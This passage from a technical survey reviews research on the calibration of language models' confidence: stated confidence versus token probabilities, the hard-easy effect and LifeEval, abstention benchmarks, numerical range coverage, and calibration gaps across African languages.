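| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +10 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +1 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +38 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | +60 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +65 | +0.02 |

For five of the six models, confidence did not help identify which matches were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was indistinguishable from zero for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no overconfidence gap. The correlation was negative for three others, which were slightly more confident when wrong. Claude Fable 5 had a positive but weak correlation.

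All of Lee's sessions used the same three texts, a deliberately misleading set in which the youngest writer's answer is the most formal. A model that confidently associates formal writing with adults will get that text wrong every time, and this alone can produce a negative correlation. Lee presents the work as a case study and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen. The study also had no human comparison, and people might have been fooled too.

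The format mattered here as well. In another version, Lee asked for a percentage for each of the three labels. GPT-4o's percentages had an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 1.34 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. With that much spread, the top label's percentage can't average more than about 62%. GPT-4o was right 34% of the time in this version, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was at most about 28 points, compared with 60 when it gave a single confidence.

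Stated confidence did much better on ordinary trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 100 questions, dropping one with a disputed answer. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement with three extra answers did worse, at 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors recurred in all three extra answers.

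These AUROCs are imprecise because one model made only nine errors and the other only eight. They also depend on corrections to the answer key. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that seven were right. This check matters because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. However, they checked only apparent errors, so the audit could raise measured accuracy but not lower it.

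### Stated confidence against token probabilities

OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had worsened the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities, and Tian and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B. Their main question was whether post-trained models could do better by simply stating their confidence. They tested five models on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, stated confidence had a lower ECE for all five. The SciQ results were more mixed:

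| ECE on SciQ | Model probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Most of the improvement on SciQ came from asking for four guesses, each with a probability, and scoring the most probable one. Tian and colleagues compare this to evidence that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking for four guesses mainly lowered confidence, since their measure of how well confidence ranked GPT-3.5's answers barely changed.

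Tian and colleagues estimated the "model probability" in this comparison by drawing ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one, because token probabilities were not available for many of the models. They therefore showed that, on questions of factual recall, stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement among ten samples.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities, using five open-weight models on four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, their AUROC rose to 0.757, higher than that of stated confidence.

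The average token probability also rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Much of the change in ranking came from telling the model to give only a short guess, probably because a chat model given a bare question tends to start with a full sentence. The method with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. Averaged over all 20, stated confidence had the higher ECE in both contexts, 0.433 against about 0.31.

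Tian's result therefore holds for several commercial models from 2023, but not for post-trained models in general. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also cites 2025 work in which models trained with reinforcement learning usually did worse with stated confidence than with token probabilities. Kim and Kang's main experiments used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it's still unclear which method works better for the largest current models.

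### Personas, and asking before the answer

A prompt can change a model's stated confidence without mentioning confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to act as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models answered science questions in groups of ten and, in a separate prompt, estimated how many they could get right. Their confidence went up when they acted as experts and down when they acted as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Telling a product's model to act as an expert could therefore make its answers sound more reliable without improving their accuracy.

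Xu and colleagues also tried personas of different races, genders and ages. Llama and Claude were underconfident with all of them, while GPT-4o's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy. The details are less reliable because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists them among those that make models underconfident.

Their method of asking for confidence without an answer had a large effect of its own. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% when it answered and rated itself together, with 31% accuracy. When it only estimated how many questions it could answer, confidence fell to 25%, with 36% accuracy on the separate answers. A gap of +56 points became −11. (The paper gives an ECE of 6 points for the second case, which can't be right because ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap.)

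This may partly be a general drop in confidence. On college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, the same method raised its ECE from 1.4 to 17.1 points.

### Choosing a method and checking the result

The best method depends on how people will use the confidence. If users will see a percentage next to each answer, the tester should ask for it with the product's own prompt, including any persona. If software will use token probabilities to decide which answers to show, Kim and Kang recommend reading them in the prompt that produced the answer. A threshold chosen in one context won't work in another if average confidence is 0.149 in one and 0.732 in the other.

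Before calculating anything, the tester should count how many different values the model used and how often it used the most common ones. If one value dominates, ECE and the gap give little information about individual answers.

The next check is to save the answers and ask for confidence again in different words. Meyer and colleagues did this with two equivalent prompts, one of which asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. Individual scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and the scores for 4–9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measures stability by the correlation between scores from different prompts. A uniform shift in scores doesn't change the correlation, so the tester should compare average confidence too.

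The saved answer should keep its exact wording and its place in the conversation. Kim and Kang found an 11-point difference in confidence between two accepted forms of the same correct answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Extra instructions, such as telling a coding agent to look for bugs before rating its work, should also stay the same.

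Finally, the tester should repeat the main comparison with a different measure of confidence. Suppose a change to the questions lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%. If stated confidence stays at 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 10 points. If token probabilities for the same answers fall from 72% to 63%, the gap grows by only 1 point. Both gaps use the same accuracy figures, so the 9-point difference comes entirely from the confidence measure. The tester could then conclude that stated confidence did not respond to the change, but not that the change made the model more overconfident by every measure.

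## Question difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977. If language models show it too, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on an easy benchmark is a poor guide to its gap on harder questions.

### The effect in people

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) summarises the experiments behind the 1977 paper. Volunteers chose between two answers and then gave the chance that they had chosen correctly, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.91, so people noticed when questions got harder but didn't lower their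 confidence nearly enough.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reported in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that overconfidence switched to underconfidence at about 75% correct.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also checked whether their result depended on the contrast between hard and easy questions, which had originally been mixed in one long test. They gave 50 hard questions to one new group and 50 easy ones to another, and calibration was essentially the same as before. Expertise also made no difference when difficulty was equal. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge questions, and were no better calibrated on psychology.

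### Eleven models on ordinary question sets

Michael and colleagues looked for the effect in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study but describe the comparison of hard and easy question sets as post hoc. Xu and colleagues had reported the same pattern in three models a year earlier, although Michael and colleagues call their own evidence of the effect in AI novel.

The overall gap of 9 points (88% confidence against 79% accuracy) covers very different results on different sets. Weighting the published results for each set by its number of questions gives 81% and 72% instead, but the same gap. Averaged over the 11 models, five of the six sets came out like this:

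| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 |

Ten of the models were underconfident on both SAT-EN and SciQ. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

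HaluEval doesn't belong in a ranking by difficulty. The models rated answers supplied by the researchers, about half of them deliberately false, so the 52% is the share of supplied answers that were true, regardless of how the models performed. A model that spotted every false answer would have an average confidence of about 52%. GPT-o3 averaged 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so it accepted nearly every answer. The prompt also told models that the supplied answer was their own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this kind of framing raises confidence.

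Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the BoolQ results either. The models got 82% of the questions right, above the accuracy at which people become underconfident, but were still overconfident by 10 points.

LSAT-AR is the most informative set because the same questions were easy for some models and hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and the two Gemini 2.5 models got 95–97% right, while the other seven models got 29–45%. Average confidence was 94% in the first group, 2 points below its accuracy, and 78% in the second, 41 points above its accuracy. Both groups answered the same questions, so wording and subject can't explain the difference. But the models differ in many ways, and the comparison covers only 86 of the 230 questions because a question was excluded unless every model gave a usable response.

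### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and the age they have reached. The model guesses the person's age at death, then gives the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, if the question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25 and the guess must be within 5 years, the model might answer 78 with 35% confidence.

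No actual person is involved, so the researchers work out the chance of success from US Social Security life tables. For a guess of $k$ years and an allowed error of $r$ years, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i ,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex and current age survives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. In the example, the sum covers deaths from 73 to 83. If 30% of men who reach 25 die at those ages, the guess scores 30%, and the model's 35% was 5 points too high.

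A question's difficulty is the chance that even the best possible guess is wrong. If the best guess would succeed 20% of the time, the difficulty is 80%. Always making the best guess would score 56.8% over the whole test. The models came close, scoring 54.2% for the five reasoning models and 52.8% for the six that Michael and colleagues call chat models. The models therefore differ in overconfidence mostly because they differ in confidence.

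The hard-easy effect was large:

| Allowed error | Mean confidence | Actual chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

The actual chance rose by 82 points between these conditions, while confidence rose by only 46.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a line to each model's gap against difficulty. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models, so when a question became 10 points harder, the gap grew by about 1.7 points for reasoning models and 7.3 for chat models. Because the guesses were close to the best possible, confidence moved by roughly one minus the slope for each one-point change in the true chance, or about 0.83 points for reasoning models and 0.27 for chat models.

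Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model but had a slope of 0.192, lower than the 0.327 of Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model. Flash also did as well as the best reasoning models on LSAT-AR. Without Flash, the chat average would be 0.84. The models also differ in size, age and training, so the comparison does not show that reasoning itself causes confidence to follow difficulty.

### What LifeEval can and can't establish

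The life tables are public, and some models had probably seen them in training. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the reasoning in the responses for signs of this. It classified 22% of responses as clearly using specific table values, 27% as showing weaker signs, and 51% as showing none. The share with clear use was 72% for DeepSeek-R1, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for GPT-o3, but zero for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.

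This is a problem for the comparison between reasoning and chat models, since several of the models with the flattest slopes also used the tables. When Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no sign of exposure, the average slopes barely changed, at 0.197 and 0.728. But this left DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 with only 35 to 45 questions each, and GPT-o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can follow difficulty well without reciting the tables. It clearly used them in only one of 751 responses, and its slope was 0.177 on the 692 responses with no sign of exposure.

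A judge can detect exposure to the tables only if it appears in the written reasoning, so a model could know the tables without showing it. But exposure doesn't explain the hard-easy effect, because a model that knows the tables could use them to state the right probability, and the effect was strongest in models that showed little sign of using them.

The larger limitation is that the wording of a LifeEval question shows how difficult it is. Guessing an age at death to within 1 year is obviously harder than to within 20. The wording of a trivia question about an obscure prize does not show its difficulty, and a model may not realise that it has the wrong person in mind. The uncertainty in LifeEval is also unusual because no amount of knowledge would let a model reliably predict a stranger's age at death. A model that does well on LifeEval may be good at working with population statistics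 but bad at recognising gaps in its own knowledge.

### How much of the effect is statistical

A model can show the whole hard-easy effect without ever changing its confidence. Suppose it always says 80%:

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | −15 |
| Medium | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Hard | 80% | 50% | +30 |
| Very hard | 80% | 20% | +60 |

If a model's confidence stays the same on every question, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows by exactly one point for each point of accuracy lost. Claude Haiku 3 behaved much like this on LifeEval, with an average confidence of 80% and a slope of 0.996. Its confidence stayed about the same as questions got harder, so the growing gap doesn't mean that hard questions made it more confident or that it had a special tendency to overrate itself on them.

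Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out when the effect must appear. Let $a$ be accuracy on a test and $c$ mean confidence, and compare many tests. Then

$$\text{cov}(a,\;c-a) = \text{cov}(a,c) - \text{var}(a).$$

The effect is present when this is negative, which happens whenever confidence rises by less than one point, on average, for each one-point rise in accuracy. This condition is very easy to meet, since confidence unrelated to the questions meets it, and so does confidence that is informative but imperfect.

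Random error is enough to produce it. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies of human judgment and found overconfidence or underconfidence in the same data, depending on how they analysed it. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model answers 300 questions on which its true chance is 90% and 300 on which it is 60%. It states the right figure two-thirds of the time and mixes up the two figures otherwise:

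| How the tester sorts the answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (true chance 90%) | 80% | 90% | −10 |
| Hard questions (true chance 60%) | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Answers given 90% confidence | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| Answers given 60% confidence | 60% | 70% | −10 |

The errors are not biased in either direction, and the overall gap is zero, but the model is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident in its most confident answers. Both results are correct, so a tester who reports one of them should say whether the answers were sorted by difficulty or by confidence.

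Luck adds to the effect. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 75% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. On quizzes of 20 questions, its score will typically differ from 75% by about 10 points. If it scores 85% on one quiz and 65% on another, the first will look easy and the model underconfident, and the second will look hard and the model overconfident, even though the quizzes are equally hard. Merkle shows that, for this reason, even judges who give exactly the right probability for every question will nearly always show the effect across tests.

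The ends of the probability scale also matter. If the true chance of a correct answer is 5%, a noisy estimate can be too low by at most 5 percentage points but too high by as much as 95.

Juslin and colleagues estimated how much of the human effect remained after correction. In their own laboratory's data, the gap fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. After they corrected for luck and for the ends of the scale, it fell by 0.20 points, with a 95% margin of error of 0.27, so the effect was no longer clearly different from zero.

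LifeEval avoids the problem of luck because its scores are calculated chances and its difficulty depends only on the question. The limits of the scale can still bias the average, but this effect looks too weak to explain the result. Juslin and colleagues estimated people's random error at about 14 points (one standard deviation). Adding error of that size to a true chance of 9.6%, and setting negative values to zero, gives an average of about 12%, whereas the models averaged 34%. Their errors could be larger than people's, but most of the difference probably arises because their confidence changes too little with difficulty.

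Michael and colleagues largely accept this explanation. They think the effect occurs because confidence is a noisy signal that varies less with difficulty than accuracy does, and that the overall 9-point gap is partly due to how hard their questions were.

So we can learn almost nothing about a model from the presence of the effect, as Merkle argues for people. The size of the effect is still informative when difficulty is measured independently. On the same LifeEval questions, slopes ranged from 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, and DeepSeek-R1's confidence is far more useful.

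Someone who relies on a 34% chance when the real chance is 10% will make the same bad decision whether the cause is a bias or, as in the statistical explanation, a weak signal. The explanation does affect the remedy, however. Subtracting the average gap of 9 points from every confidence score would reduce overconfidence on LSAT-AR from 25 points to 16, but it would increase underconfidence on SAT-EN from 12 points to 21. Confidence has to follow difficulty more closely, which a uniform cut can't achieve.

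### Defining difficulty for a model

Outside LifeEval, testers rarely have a table that gives the best possible score, so they need another way to sort questions by difficulty. Human labels, such as school level or an expert's rating, are often poor guides to how hard a question is for a model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, for instance, Claude 3 Sonnet got 52% of college physics questions right but only 49% of high-school ones.

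*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared human measures of question difficulty with difficulty estimated from models' results. It made these estimates using item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the human and model-based measures were only weakly correlated. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set covering many subjects, most of the correlations were zero or negative. Where experts had rated questions as easy, medium or hard, the questions in each category were spread roughly evenly from easy to hard for models.

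A tester who sorts questions by such labels might find no hard-easy effect because the "hard" questions weren't hard for the model. Difficulties estimated from model results worked better. Accuracy fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose, even for models whose results weren't used in the estimates.

Estimates of this kind need a lot of data. *RIDE* (2025) fitted them to the answers of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems and still had trouble with sparse data. A simple test may not need such elaborate estimates, since the share of models that got a problem wrong correlated with human ratings about as well as the fitted difficulty did.

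Asking the model to rate how hard questions are is a poor way to sort them by difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident*, models could recognise the hardest economics problems as hard, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their own success. The same weakness presumably keeps confidence from falling on hard questions, so sorting questions by these ratings would hide part of the overconfidence the tester is looking for.

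A model's own accuracy is the most relevant measure of difficulty, because a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another, but it is also the easiest measure to misuse. If a tester labels questions "hard" because the model got them wrong, accuracy on the hard questions is zero by construction, and any confidence looks like overconfidence. A weaker form of the same problem appears whenever the tester uses the same answers to estimate difficulty and to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. Using separate answers avoids this. For example, the tester can run each question ten times, estimate difficulty from five runs and measure the gap on the other five. The tester can also estimate difficulty from other models' results, provided that the same questions are hard for those models.

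Comparisons between strong and weak models need the same care. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Its title refers to the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's estimates were closer to its results. The same pattern would appear if all six models had similar confidence but different accuracy, so it doesn't by itself show that weak models are worse at judging themselves.

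The way questions are chosen can affect overconfidence even when difficulty is held constant. Juslin and colleagues compared studies that drew questions at random from a natural set, such as all large German cities, with studies that selected them some other way. People were overconfident by 1 point on the random sets and 9 points on the others. Difficulty explained part of the difference, but on hard sets matched at 65% correct, overconfidence was still 5 points on the random sets and 10 on the others. They argue that hand-picked questions include too many on which normally reliable clues lead to the wrong answer. Benchmarks built by keeping the questions that current models fail are likely to include too many of these as well, and would then exaggerate overconfidence even compared with everyday questions of equal difficulty.

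## Question type, subject and language

A model may be more overconfident about people than about places because the questions about people are harder, or because its confidence tracks correctness less closely on those questions.

### Dates, numbers, people and places

Chhikara split the SimpleQA questions by the kind of answer they call for. Nine models answered each question twice, once freely and once with four options. Averaged over the models, ECE came out like this:

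| Answer type | Questions | ECE, free answer | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1,418 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Number | 663 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Person | 1,041 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Place | 427 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

These results don't support Chhikara's conclusion that calibration failures persist particularly on questions about people. In free answers, calibration was no worse on questions about people than on those about dates or numbers, and people were clearly the worst type for only one model, Gemma2-9B. With options, questions about people had the lowest average ECE and were the best type outright for six of the nine models. Chhikara suggests that similar names and overlapping roles confuse the models. This may well lower accuracy, but the results show no special miscalibration on questions about people that would need explaining.

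In free answers, every model had its lowest or joint lowest ECE on place questions. At the models' average accuracy of about 12% on SimpleQA, the difference in one model's accuracy between the place and person questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a difference of 0.08 in ECE is probably real and a difference of 0.01 is not. But Chhikara also reports that the models answered place questions relatively well, so these questions may have had a lower ECE only because they were easier.

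The four types don't cover the whole dataset either. Chhikara describes them as a division of all 4,326 questions, but the counts add up to 3,549. The other 777 presumably have answers of other kinds, such as titles, and the paper gives no separate results for them.

### Questions with no valid answer

Some questions have no right answer, either because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false. Any direct answer a model gives to such a question is wrong, so any confidence in it is too high.

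Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. They sorted them into six kinds:

- nobody knows the answer
- the premise is false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background lacks a key fact
- the user's intention is unclear

For example, a user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. A model passes if it declines, expresses uncertainty or points out the problem. Its score, abstention recall, is the share of these questions it passes.

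The 20 models, from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, did well on questions that nobody can answer but struggled with the other kinds of question. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments were correct for 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

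Abstention recall doesn't measure calibration. A direct answer implies confidence but doesn't give a number, so a tester can't calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. The metric also counts a brief caveat the same as a flat refusal.

Many newer models still fail to reject nonsensical questions, though the best have improved greatly. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% and GPT-4o-mini only 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, so it helped grade its own answers. A bigger weakness is that every question is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Adding sensible questions in the same style would show whether a high score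 reflects judgment or a habit of objecting.

#### Whether confidence falls

Neither test measures whether a model is less confident on these questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured this with token probabilities from five open-weight models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner's first test used SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Gemma 2 2B's confidence was 0.77 standard deviations above average when it answered correctly, 0.23 below average when it got an answerable question wrong, and 0.05 below average on unanswerable questions.

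Confidence was therefore about as low on unanswerable questions as on ordinary mistakes. Three of the other models showed the same pattern. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, confidence differed slightly between the two.

The second test used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, half of which rest on a false premise. Confidence hardly distinguished these from the sound questions, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound helped a little, but the best AUROC was only 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84. Telling a model to check premises before answering didn't solve the problem, because it then challenged sound premises as well as false ones.

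Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two groups of Reddit questions with an AUROC of about 0.7, so the networks do contain some of the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models also distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally, but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

Wagner also shows that a classifier can often separate answerable from unanswerable questions by their wording alone. On SelfAware, a classifier based only on which words each question contained reached an AUROC of 0.87, because the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. The 0.97 to 0.99 reached by classifiers trained on internal activity may therefore partly reflect wording. On the Reddit questions, which share a source, words alone gave only 0.59.

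#### Questions that look unknowable

Models are less confident on some questions they can't answer. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented countries, its confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

Stated confidence can respond in the same way. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 50 multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer without having seen the place in question, such as what colour a kiosk on a particular corner in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing one of four options correctly. The best-calibrated models were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, was slightly underconfident on these questions.

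This may make the models look better than they are. The confidence scale gave 25 as the value for a random guess, which could have prompted the models to answer 25. The questions may also be easier to guess than they look, since some kiosk colours are more common than others. There were only 50 questions, so a human volunteer's score of 28% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

One explanation that fits all these results is that models become less confident when a question looks unknowable. A kiosk's colour on a given day is obviously hard to know, whereas a false premise inside an ordinary question is easy to miss. This is still a guess, because the studies used different models and different measures of confidence. But the contrast is large enough that testers should report results for obviously unknowable questions separately from results for questions with a hidden false premise.

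### Numerical ranges

In most tests, the model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. For range questions, the tester sets the confidence, say 90%, and the model sets the width of the range. (Michael and colleagues did the reverse in LifeEval, setting the width and having the model give its confidence.) Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a model's 90% ranges have 63% coverage, the overconfidence gap is 27 points.

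A model could get perfect coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges, so testers also use the Winkler score, which penalises width. For a range from $L$ to $U$ and a requested confidence of $1-\alpha$,

$$\text{score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d ,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the range contains it. Lower is better. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20 points. If the true value is 23, a range of 10 to 20 scores 10 + 20 × 3 = 70, while the wider range of 5 to 25 scores only 20.

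#### Ranges that don't widen

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small commercial models on 500 estimation questions from a science competition. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, in this case 10¹³. GPT-4o-mini's ranges came out like this:

| Requested confidence | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | +27 |
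| 95% | 59% | +36 |
| 99% | 64% | +35 |

Asking the models for a higher confidence level barely changed how often their ranges contained the true answer, so the gap between requested and actual coverage grew mostly because the requested level rose. Averaged over the models, 99% ranges contained the true answer about 65% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a random slice of the probability distribution it has inferred. If the slice holds a share $\beta$ of the total probability, a range meant to cover $1-\alpha$ of cases covers only $\beta(1-\alpha)$. With $\beta = 0.65$, the predicted coverage is about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to the measured coverage. But a model that gave almost the same range regardless of the level requested would produce similar figures, so the match is weak evidence for the theory.

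The way of asking mattered here too. Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities instead of asking it to write them, and those ranges covered 85%, 89% and 90%, much closer to the requested levels.

The researchers also corrected the ranges the model wrote. They measured how far the true values fell outside the model's ranges on a separate set of questions, then widened every new range by the amount that would have made those earlier ranges contain the requested share of true values. This method, called conformal prediction, brought coverage close to the target. It guarantees coverage only on average, and only if the new questions resemble the old ones, so the correction could fail if the type of question changes.

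#### Forecasts by 2026 models

Stronger models are also overconfident. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities that news stories reported between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could search news articles from before that period. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained the reported value 79.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek V3.2, which came last. The margin of error is about 3 points, so even the best model was clearly overconfident. These questions differ too much from the estimation questions to show how much models have improved.

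When the prompt asked for a range with no stated confidence level instead of a 90% range, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Users who ask only for "a range" will therefore tend to get a narrower one than users who ask for a 90% range.

Coverage also fell as the true values got larger. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. That may be right, but the size of a number depends partly on its unit. For example, the benchmark records an annual climate finance pledge of $300 billion as 300. Grouping answers by true value also partly groups them by how unexpected they were, because a quantity that rises unexpectedly can move into a higher group and is more likely to fall outside the model's range.

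The researchers are more cautious about why coverage was about 86% when a model searched once but 65% when it searched five times. They argue that searching probably didn't make the ranges worse, because models search more when a question is hard. Large quantities may also be harder to forecast, so the same caution should apply to the results for them.

### Language

Translation offers a cleaner comparison because the content of the question stays the same. Grimbly compared 16 African languages with English, mainly on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions professionally translated into each language. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered about 69% correctly in English and 35% in the African languages. ECE for token probabilities rose from about 0.24 in English to 0.43, and AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.60.

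The same question can still be harder in one language than another. A model that reads Wolof poorly may fail a question in Wolof that it finds easy in English. To adjust for difficulty, Grimbly scored each English question by how many of about 5,200 other models got it wrong, and then changed which English questions went into the comparison:

| English questions used | AUROC, African minus English |
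|---|---|
| All of them | −0.216 |
| The hardest ones, until English accuracy matches African accuracy | +0.015 |
| All of them, with extra weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 |
| All of them, compared within ten bands of equal English difficulty | −0.191 |

The difference in AUROC between the African languages and English almost disappeared when accuracy was matched by using only the hardest English questions. Calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English on all questions, but 0.09 lower in the matched comparison.

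Language may still matter, because the two sets of questions give the same accuracy for different reasons. The comparison sets ordinary questions in a language the models read badly against unusually misleading questions in English, which they read well. Most models get the hardest English questions wrong, and the tested models often did so with high confidence. Selecting these questions also changed the mix of subjects, raising the share on global facts from 21% to 37%.

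Comparing within bands of equal English difficulty has the opposite weakness. In the four easiest bands, the models were still 46 to 56 points less accurate in the African languages, so questions in the same band were harder for them in those languages than in English. This comparison left between 54% and 91% of the difference in AUROC, depending on the difficulty score and the weighting. Grimbly concludes that the data can't show whether this remainder reflects weaker confidence or harder questions, and recommends reporting both the raw difference and an adjusted one.

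The practical effect is large either way. If a model answers only the questions it is most confident about and must keep its error rate as low as in English, it could answer just 7.6% of the questions in the African languages. With the same answers, that share would rise to about 51% if the model were always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Recalibration cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not raise the share, because it left the answers in the same order of confidence.

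#### Stated confidence in African languages

Stated confidence did worse than token probability in the African languages, but not in English:

| | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
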